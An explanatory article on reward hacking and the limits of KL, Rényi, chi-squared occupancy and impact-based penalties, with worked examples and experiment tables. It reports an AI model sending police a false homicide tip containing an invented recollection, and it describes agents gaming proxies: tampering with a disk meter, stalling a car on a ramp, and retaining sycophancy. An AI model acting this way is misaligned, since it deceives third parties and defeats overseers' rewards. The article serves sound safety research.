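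These gains are modest, and the new penalty still behaves much like the old one, with a correlation of 0.917 between the two in the summarisation runs. Na and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic similarity measure, to check whether texts with smaller penalties were closer in meaning to the reference's texts. For summaries, the correlation rose from 0.17 with the old penalty to 0.22 with the new one. For conversations, it rose from 0.02 to 0.17, so even the new penalty is only weakly related to similarity in meaning.

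A larger problem for safety is that words with similar embeddings can have very different consequences. "Cache" and "backup" both name folders, and payments of 1,000 and 9,000 dollars differ by one digit. If the embeddings of such words are close together, as they may well be, this method penalizes a dangerous substitution less. The method accepts any table of penalties for substituting one word for another, so developers could replace the embedding distances with penalties that better reflect real consequences, but someone would have to work out those consequences first.

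### The same price for lunch and a bank transfer

Suppose an office assistant receives a request that the reference policy would approve with probability 0.3. A policy that always approves it has a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, whether the request is for lunch or for a bank transfer of a million dollars. The harmless opening phrase produces a divergence 17 times as large.

In the penalty's defense, the reference already approves the transfer 30% of the time, so approving it every time makes the expected loss at most 3.3 times as large. Most of the problem is therefore with the reference. A better reference would distinguish honest requests from fraudulent ones. If it approved a fraudulent transfer only once in 10,000 times, the penalty for always approving such transfers would be 9.2 nats.

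Even then, training weakens the protection by averaging the divergence over prompts. A policy can change completely in rare situations without adding much to the average. If one request in 100 is fraudulent and the new policy handles all the others as before, its average divergence is only 0.09 nats per request.

When two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the penalty doesn't favor either one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the optimal policy's preference between them then depends only on the proxy reward. This does no harm if the proxy ranks them correctly. But suppose the reference is equally likely to approve or refuse a transfer, and the reward model gives approval one extra point because users like to hear yes. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy approves 88% of the time.

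### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed this and several other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page contained a police tip form.

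Anthropic had forbidden its Claude model to open or log into accounts, buy anything, type in personal data or send anything destructive, but its instructions allowed the model to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's tip to the police was three sentences long. In it, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

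The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic notified them in October. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. A tip that got past the spam filter could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

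Anthropic does not appear to have reported a divergence from any reference policy for this run, so it is unclear how unusual the behaviour was for the model. But nothing in the text suggests a large divergence. The same three sentences would be ordinary and harmless in a crime story. They became a false report because the model submitted them through a police form, which takes one short action. If a reference policy would submit the completed form half the time, a policy that always submits it diverges by only 0.69 nats.

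### High scores at almost no divergence

The approvals show that a harmful act can add little divergence if it is fairly likely under the reference policy. With a bad enough reward, a policy can also exploit acts that are extremely rare under the reference while its divergence stays close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this result and names it after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

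They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The theorem has these premises:

- Under the reference, the proxy reward has a finite average but a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.
- Actions have predictable results, and the reward depends only on the final state. A model writing one answer satisfies this, because each token it chooses is simply added to the text.

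It follows that for any target score and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget has a higher average score than the target. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the utility.

The policy in the proof aims for scores above some very high threshold, but only rarely. Suppose that under the reference the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that exceeds t with probability 10/t raises the average score by more than 10 points, and the divergence falls as the threshold rises:

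| Threshold t | Reference exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in a million responses | 10% of responses | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | Once in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | Once in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | Once in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

A higher threshold makes the exploit rarer under the reference, which raises the log-ratio, but the log-ratio grows more slowly than the required frequency falls. This does not hold for a light tail. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would require a divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold.

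To turn this into a policy for a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its score. They split the divergence as before, with scores in place of meanings. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the wording part is zero and all the divergence comes from changing how likely each score is.

If utility has a light tail under the reference, a tiny divergence can barely change average true utility, so nearly all of the policy's higher score must be error. The theorem implies that the policy is about as good as the reference despite its enormous score, not that it is disastrous. If utility has a heavy tail on the bad side, though, the average harm could also be large.

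Training may not find such a policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of e^{r/β} under the reference is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, in which case utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. In these runs, a policy can keep raising its score by making its exploits more extreme, and its real quality may fall as a result.

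Selecting responses by a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a system, like a quantilizer, chooses at random among responses that score above a threshold, and the error in the score is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the chosen responses falls back to the reference's average, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. Even then, the quantilizer's cap on harm still holds.

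### What the measured tails suggest

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Plots of Starling's scores on random strings were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail, but random strings are much less like the output of a real reference policy than the chat model's texts are.

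Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of responses would raise the divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is strong evidence against an easy exploit of the kind in the table, although the search could not cover every possible string. A heavy tail in the reward of current models therefore looks like something to guard against but unlikely to be an everyday problem.

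Light tails don't explain why overoptimisation happens, though. The paper proves that if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without bound. Gao and colleagues instead saw the gold score fall after a certain point. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, though they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

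One of their examples shows that errors whose size depends on quality can do damage even when they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model is perfectly accurate except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors are large. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to these mediocre responses, so even the strictest selection can't raise quality much beyond one standard deviation above average.

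Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by limiting the reward to a fixed range, as the pass-or-fail rewards in many recipes for agents already do. But a limit can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really do have heavy tails. If all losses beyond some limit receive the same reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

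### Penalties that grow faster than KL

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the heavy-tailed reward and change the penalty. They use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α greater than 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

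The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared probability ratio under the reference policy, minus one.

Raising the ratios to a power makes rare exploits expensive. For the policies in the table above, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats as the threshold rises, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 18.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the average reward when the tail is of the form exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails where θ is below 1. Their theorem does not cover the 1/t³ tail in the table, which is heavier still. A budget of order 2 works there too, however, because the reward has a finite standard deviation σ, and the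 average can rise by at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

They also show that best-of-n sampling avoids the worst of the problem for tails of the form exp(−t^θ). This is consistent with the fact that best-of-n sampling can make any output at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

The researchers had to create the heavy tails, since common reward models seem to be light-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small proxy reward model and raised the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of responses but greatly stretches the extremes. A larger reward model served as the gold standard. The gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores, instead of raising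 them to a power, produced the same pattern.

This is good support for the theory, but the comparison may favor the Rényi penalties. All the runs used β = 1, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. The Rényi penalties therefore restrain the policy more at the same β, which alone could explain some of the stability.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies rewards with a fixed maximum. The "tail" describes how much of the reference policy's output scores close to that maximum, and the paper treats it as different for each prompt. Measurements on a broad sample of text, such as those on Starling, could therefore miss particular prompts on which extreme scores dominate.

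None of these penalties distinguishes an exploit from a harmless habit. A policy that uses the one-in-a-billion opening phrase in 1% of its replies has the same divergences as the policy in the table with a threshold of 1,000: 0.15 nats of KL and 11.5 nats at order 2. Moving from KL to order 2 raises the penalty for both. Changing the order also doesn't separate the two approvals, because lunch and the transfer have the same probabilities and therefore the same divergence at any order.

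### The same cases under impact measures

An outcome divergence compares the distributions of chosen variables under the two policies. This measure and attainable utility preservation both require a description of the world, so we have to add some details to the examples.

Suppose the company has $2 million in its account, lunch costs $15, and the designers track only the account balance and the server's settings. There are ten auxiliary goals with equal attainable reward. The reward for one is proportional to the account balance, and the rewards for the other nine depend only on the company's files. In the tampering case, the reference policy tampers with the disk meter once in a billion runs, and the new policy does so in 1% of runs. The earth mover's distance in this table counts only dollars, and the last column omits the penalty's strength λ.

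| Change | KL between texts (nats) | KL between outcomes (nats) | Earth mover's distance between outcomes | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open with the rare phrase | 20.7 | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| Always approve lunch | 1.2 | 1.2 | $10.50 | 0.00000075 |
| Always approve the $1 million transfer | 1.2 | 1.2 | $700,000 | 0.05 |
| Always refuse the transfer | 0.36 | 0.36 | $300,000 | 0 |
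| Tamper with the disk meter in 1% of runs | 0.15 | 0.15 | $0 | 0 |
| Send the police a false tip | Not reported | 0 | $0 | 0 |

Comparing outcomes removes the penalty for the opening phrase. If we group texts by outcome instead of meaning, the KL divergence between outcomes is the first part of the split, which excludes the wording. But it is still the same for lunch and the transfer, because it depends on how likely the outcomes are and not on how far apart they are. The earth mover's distance and attainable utility preservation both give lunch and the transfer values that differ by a factor of about 67,000.

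These measures do better on the transfer but make other errors. A million-dollar payroll and a million-dollar theft reduce the account by the same amount, so attainable utility preservation gives both a penalty of 0.05. It gives no penalty for refusing an urgent payment, because refusing has the same effect on the account as doing nothing. The earth mover's distance does count the refusal, but if the request was fraudulent, refusing it is an improvement over the reference and still counts as an impact of $300,000.

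Harmless details can also produce a large divergence when the measure compares outcomes in the world. If the designers include file names among their variables and the agent gives a temporary file a name that the reference would choose once in a billion runs, the KL divergence between outcomes is again 20.7 nats. Attainable utility preservation would usually not penalise the new name, which is an advantage over divergence.

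None of these measures easily penalises the tampering. The KL divergence between outcomes can't exceed the divergence between trajectories, so no choice of variables would raise it above 0.15 nats. Attainable utility preservation could penalise tampering if one of the auxiliary goals depended on the meter, but with a heavy-tailed score, a large enough error would outweigh the penalty at any fixed λ. Armstrong and Levinstein capped the AI's goal so that achievements couldn't outweigh its impact, and a cap would help here too.

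In this set-up, none of the impact measures responds to the police tip, because neither the variables nor the goals have anything to do with the police. An outcome divergence would detect the tip if the variables included the number of tips in the police records, but someone would have to think of adding that variable before the run. More auxiliary goals might not help, since the agent can still do nearly everything it could before sending the tip. The detectives and anyone they might wrongly suspect could lose something, but attainable utility preservation measures only what the agent itself can still achieve.

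## Small changes in action, large changes in state

A policy can stay close to the reference at every step and still lead to a very different state. For example, a controller might give insulin to a person with diabetes every few minutes. It can give a standard dose, which lowers their blood sugar by one unit, or a slightly smaller dose, which lets it rise by one unit. The reference policy gives each dose half the time, so blood sugar stays around its starting level. A new policy, trained to save money on insulin, gives the smaller dose 60% of the time.

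The new policy diverges from the reference by only 0.02 nats at each step. After 400 steps, though, the patient's blood sugar has risen by 80 units on average, while under the reference it would rarely have moved by more than 40. The two distributions of final readings diverge by 8 nats. This is consistent with the bound on whole trajectories, because 400 steps at 0.02 nats each also add up to 8. But anyone who looked only at the average divergence per step would think the two policies were nearly the same.

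### Where a policy spends its time

The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is just below 1, so later steps count slightly less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the reward function averaged over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under any reward function of states and actions, including one that nobody has written down.

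If both policies look only at the current state, the chain rule splits the KL divergence between their occupancy measures into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_\pi(s) \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)}_{\text{states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{average step}}$$

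A penalty on the average per-step divergence leaves out the divergence between state distributions. In the insulin example with γ = 0.99, the average step contributes 0.02 nats and the states contribute 1.33. By the data-processing inequality, their total can't exceed the discounted sum of the per-step divergences, which is 2.01 nats here.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Their reference policy imitated a standard insulin controller. The true reward measured the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. One policy trained on the proxy was only a little more likely than the reference to give slightly less insulin, but its patients' glucose levels were typically far outside the healthy range.

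### A proxy that works for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it goes along with what they want under familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, commutes are shorter when average speeds are higher. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a program to maximise average speed by controlling a few cars among simulated human drivers. The program permanently stopped a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. This raised the average speed, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never finished their commutes.

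Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference. A correlated proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in states that the reference never visits. The definition also covers learned reward models, because ρ is at least 1 − ε if the model's mean squared error under the reference is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance.

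Their main theorem limits how misleading a rise in the proxy can be. Let G be the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference, and let G̃ be its gain in proxy reward, measured in the same way. If the new policy visits only states and actions that the reference sometimes visits, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

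To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an error with mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², the same limit that applied to heavy-tailed rewards. The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) of the gain in the proxy, and the rest is ρ times the gain in true reward.

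The theorem suggests training the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where J is average reward, R̃ is the proxy and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. The correlation sets the strength of the penalty: λ is 0.87σ when ρ is 0.5 and 0.44σ when ρ is 0.9. The reference has a gain of zero and a penalty of zero, so a policy that really maximises this objective can't earn less true reward than the reference. It may not earn more, either. For any ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the theorem can't guarantee an improvement for any policy.

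The choice of chi-squared over KL matters more for occupancy measures than for responses, because one action is a tiny share of a long run. Suppose an agent's runs last 10,000 steps. The reference policy sends the police a false tip in one run in a million, while a new policy sends one in every run and otherwise behaves the same. If all steps count equally, the KL divergence between their occupancy measures is 0.0013 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

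### Learning to tell two policies apart

Developers can read the probability of an action directly from a model, but they have to estimate how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In each round, the program runs both policies in the environment and trains the discriminator to guess which policy produced each pair of state and action. If the discriminator is well trained, its output d(s, a) equals the logarithm of μ_π/μ_ref. The program estimates χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the new policy's behaviour, and then updates the policy with PPO using the reward

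$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\, e^{d(s,a)}$$

The method is called occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. It caps the penalty on each step because the exponential can become enormous, but the cap weakens the penalty in the rarest states. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. A bigger practical problem is that every round needs fresh runs of both the reference policy and the new one. These runs are easy in a simulator, but on a company's live server they would take time and could do damage.

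The experiments used five environments. Two were the insulin and traffic simulators. The third was a simulated pandemic, in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out some political costs. The fourth was a small gridworld, in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth was a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the scores of a small reward model, with a much larger reward model's scores treated as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic scores are in thousands.

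| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
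| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In the glucose simulator, nearly all of the improvement came from including states in the penalty. None of the 14 strengths tested for the KL penalty on actions beat the reference. Switching from KL to chi-squared added little there but accounted for most of the improvement in the tomato world. Chi-squared was also more reliable for the chatbot. One of the five KL runs won only 12% of comparisons with the reference, as judged by GPT-4o mini, while the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54%.

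These results are good evidence that a suitable occupancy penalty can work, but not that developers could find one. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which nobody has in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses some of the same environments and also relies on the true reward to choose the type of divergence. Training is also imperfect, as the glucose results show. The strongest chi-squared penalty on states and actions should have kept the controller closest to the reference, but the controller scored −113, well below the reference's −72.6.

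### Why a small average guarantees nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising the average divergence per step can't guarantee an improvement. For any choice of KL, chi-squared or a similar divergence, and any increasing function applied to the average, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the reference.

The important part of that environment has two states. The agent starts in a good state, which the proxy underrates, and can move permanently to a bad state, which the proxy overrates. The agent may also start in other states where the proxy is accurate, and these keep the overall correlation positive. At each step in the good state, the reference moves to the bad one with probability 1 − γ. The new policy does so with twice that probability. For runs that start in the good state, the results are:

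| γ | Average divergence per step (nats) | Total divergence (nats) | Time in bad state, reference | Time in bad state, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.22 | 47% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.0013 | 0.20 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.999 | 0.00013 | 0.19 | 50% | 67% |

The average and the times are discounted, but the total is not. As γ approaches 1, the agent makes the same decision over more steps, with a smaller chance of moving at each one. The average shrinks towards zero, while the total approaches ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats. The harm stays about the same, so a penalty on the average becomes very small relative to the harm.

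This agrees with the earlier guarantee, which applied to the total divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a total of 0.19 nats can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 0.31. Here, the chance of finding the agent in the bad state at a random moment rises by 0.17. A budget for the whole run therefore limits the harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the new policy is better than the reference.

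Summing the penalties instead of averaging them makes no difference if the agent also sums a reward for every step, because both sums grow in proportion. Language-model training usually avoids this problem by giving one reward for a whole response and subtracting the total divergence. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures also works in the example, because when γ is close to 1, the penalty is at least 1.4 times the gain in proxy reward, whatever the correlation.

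### Chatbots and agents with tools

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of divergence are the same. The prompt is the state and the reply is the action, and training doesn't change which prompts people send. The KL divergences are also equal if we treat each token as a separate action and add up the steps, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Penalising the total KL divergence between replies therefore also penalises the divergence between occupancy measures.

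Laidlaw and colleagues expect the divergence in actions and the divergence in states to differ as developers train agents over several turns or with tools. Whether they differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's full transcript, including every command and response, the KL divergences still agree, because two different histories never lead to the same state.

They separate if the designers describe the state more briefly, for example by listing the files on a server. An agent that clears the cache then reaches the same state whether it writes its log in English or Latin. The designers would also have to penalise only states, not actions, because writing in Latin is still an unusual action. The theorem allows this if both rewards depend only on the state. But somebody has to decide to include the backup in the description and leave out the log's language, which is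 the same kind of decision that impact measures require.

An argument from AI safety forums favours measuring changes in outcomes for a similar reason. It starts with an imaginary machine that can bring about any outcome. When someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, it does so by blowing up the building. Training methods have increasingly limited how much each update changes action probabilities. According to the argument, this makes such unexpected plans less likely, but an update should ideally change the distribution of outcomes as little as possible. One reply is that a KL penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural and hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking.

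The insulin example supports the preference for outcomes, and the reply is fair when the penalty is small compared with the reward for a whole run. But the reply is overstated if it means that KL divergence doesn't account for plans. If the reference policy would almost never blow up the building, a policy that usually does has a large total divergence, even if each sentence sounds natural. Limits on each update protect much less, because they don't cap the total change.

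### Preparing for the worst true reward

A policy trained with ORPO may do well under one true reward and badly under another that has the same correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore consider every true reward with a given correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. In the same units as before, the gain in that worst case is

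$$\rho\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \tilde G^2}$$

This is the exact worst case, so it is never below the earlier bound. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation, with χ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the earlier theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.43 and the new formula guarantees 0.46. For a policy that raises the proxy, both formulas reach zero when χ² equals G̃²/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3 here. They therefore guarantee an improvement for the same policies, but training may produce a different one.

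Liu and colleagues also trained the discriminator more thoroughly. In the original version it received only a few updates per round, and the policy still visited some states that the reference didn't. The next table compares the original ORPO with the new method. The worst-case scores use a scale on which the reference scores zero, and the glucose and traffic rewards are again in thousands.

| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
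|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Traffic | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.75 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method did much better in most of the worst cases, though it earned less true reward than ORPO in three of the five environments. All the worst-case scores are below zero, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference, though most did.

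Its developers also chose the assumed correlation without looking at the true reward, by taking the value that gave the best worst-case score. This is more realistic, but the results depend heavily on the value chosen. Liu and colleagues tried nine correlations in each of four environments, and the trained policy beat the reference in only 13 of the 36 cases. The glucose controller trained with an assumed correlation of 0.1 scored −169, about twice as bad as the reference, even though assuming too low a correlation should only make a policy cautious. The theory assumes exact optimisation and accurate estimates of the divergence, and the experiments probably had neither.

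A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulator. This rules out many strange rewards, and the worst-case scores rose above zero, to 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But even this stronger guarantee depended on having the right list of features. The scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers used the features of the true reward, including some that were missing from the proxy.

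### When no penalty strength works

Sometimes the policy the designers want is also far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied this problem in four gridworlds. In one of them, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but it can flip a switch that makes each rock appear worth ten points. For each world, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the proxy and a policy that pursued the true reward. They then looked for a penalty strength that would rank the intended policy above the other two.

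In the world with the switch, the experiments never found a penalty strength that ruled out the exploit but still allowed the intended behaviour. They covered two divergences and two ways of adding randomness to the policies, which makes 16 combinations across the four worlds. In nine of these, none of the ten training runs had a suitable strength.

Opryshko and colleagues only ranked policies that they had already trained, so their result doesn't show that training with the penalty would fail. Such training might find a policy between the reference and the intended one. The result helps explain why the earlier tomato experiment went so well. Its reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added, so it was already close to good behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference trained in a version of the world without the exploit, and found a suitable penalty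 strength in at most 30% of runs.

### How close this comes to an impact measure

An occupancy penalty is closer to an impact measure than a penalty on the average step, because it compares the situations that two policies bring about. It detects a gradual rise in blood sugar even when every dose looks ordinary. But it still depends on how rare a state is under the reference, not on how bad it is. Suppose the description of the server includes the language of the log, and the reference writes the log in Latin once in 1,000 runs and deletes the backup once in 100. Then √χ² is 31.6 for a policy that always writes in Latin and 9.9 for one that always deletes the backup. The penalty for the harmless change is 3.2 times the penalty for the harmful one, compared with 1.5 times under KL.

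Useful changes can be as unfamiliar as harmful ones. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the chi-squared penalty allowed about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved in the glucose and traffic simulators. In the pandemic simulator, even the best occupancy penalty allowed only about a fifth.

The reason for the penalty is also different. In the theorem, the states that the reference visits matter because the proxy is fairly reliable there, not because they are worth preserving. If the proxy were perfect, λ would be zero and the agent could change the world without penalty. An overlooked side effect counts as an error in the proxy, and in principle the penalty can account for it very well. Suppose the disk-space score has a standard deviation of one point under the reference, losing the backup does 100 points of damage, and the reference loses it in one run in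 a million, regardless of the score. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is then 0.995. If we treat each run as a single state, a policy that always deletes the backup incurs a penalty of 99.5 points, almost equal to the damage.

But to set that penalty, the company would have to know the correlation. It could have people judge the true results of a sample of the reference's runs, but even a large sample would probably include no lost backup. The score and the judgements would then agree perfectly, so the estimated correlation would be one and the penalty zero.

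## The reference policy and the do-nothing baseline

A penalty depends on what it compares the agent against and how it measures the distance. A reference policy gives the probability of each action that a trusted actor, or a model of one, would take in the agent's present situation. A do-nothing baseline is the course of events that would occur without the agent. Either can be a poor guide, because trusted actors have bad habits and doing nothing is sometimes disastrous.

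Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines for impact measures. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing.

One of their gridworlds shows the problem with using the starting state as the baseline. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Under both inaction baselines, the customer eats the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

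A per-step KL penalty most resembles the stepwise baseline. At every step, it compares the agent's next action with what the reference policy would do in the same situation, regardless of how the agent got there. The table shows what each method treats as normal in three cases: a reference policy that sometimes deletes backups, a car at speed on a highway, and a server whose backup the agent deleted an hour ago.

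| Measured from | Reference deletes backups | Car at speed | Backup already deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Backup intact | Car where it started | Backup intact |
| Inaction | Backup intact | Parked, or crashed if the agent took over a moving car | Backup intact |
| Stepwise inaction | Backup intact | Crashed | Backup gone |
| Reference policy | Backup deleted at the usual rate | Ordinary driving | Whatever the reference does next |

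### A reference with a bad habit

Suppose the reference deletes the backup in 10% of runs. A policy that does the same has zero divergence. A policy that never deletes it diverges by only 0.11 nats, so the penalty hardly discourages this improvement, but doesn't encourage it either. If the reference deletes the backup in 90% of runs, a policy that never deletes it diverges by 2.3 nats. All three do-nothing baselines count every deletion as a change, because the backup would have survived without the agent.

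Some corrections to training can also leave the base model's flaws in place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds a constraint that keeps an unwanted behaviour from becoming more common, on average, than it was in the base model. The solution is the usual exponential tilt, with a penalty for the behaviour subtracted from the reward. If the base model flatters 30% of users, the trained model may still flatter 30%.

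Inaction baselines can also include harm, because bad things happen without the agent. If a faulty script is going to delete the backup at midnight, both inaction baselines eventually include the deletion. A measure that counts only losses gives an agent no credit for cancelling the script, and attainable utility preservation, which also counts gains, penalises the agent for it. The starting-state baseline does favour saving the backup, because the backup exists at the start, and it favours taking away the customer's sushi for the same reason.

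### A car that cannot simply stop

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. The stepwise baseline therefore compares each moment of driving with a likely crash. The ordinary inaction baseline is safe if the car was parked when the agent took control, but not if a human handed over control at full speed.

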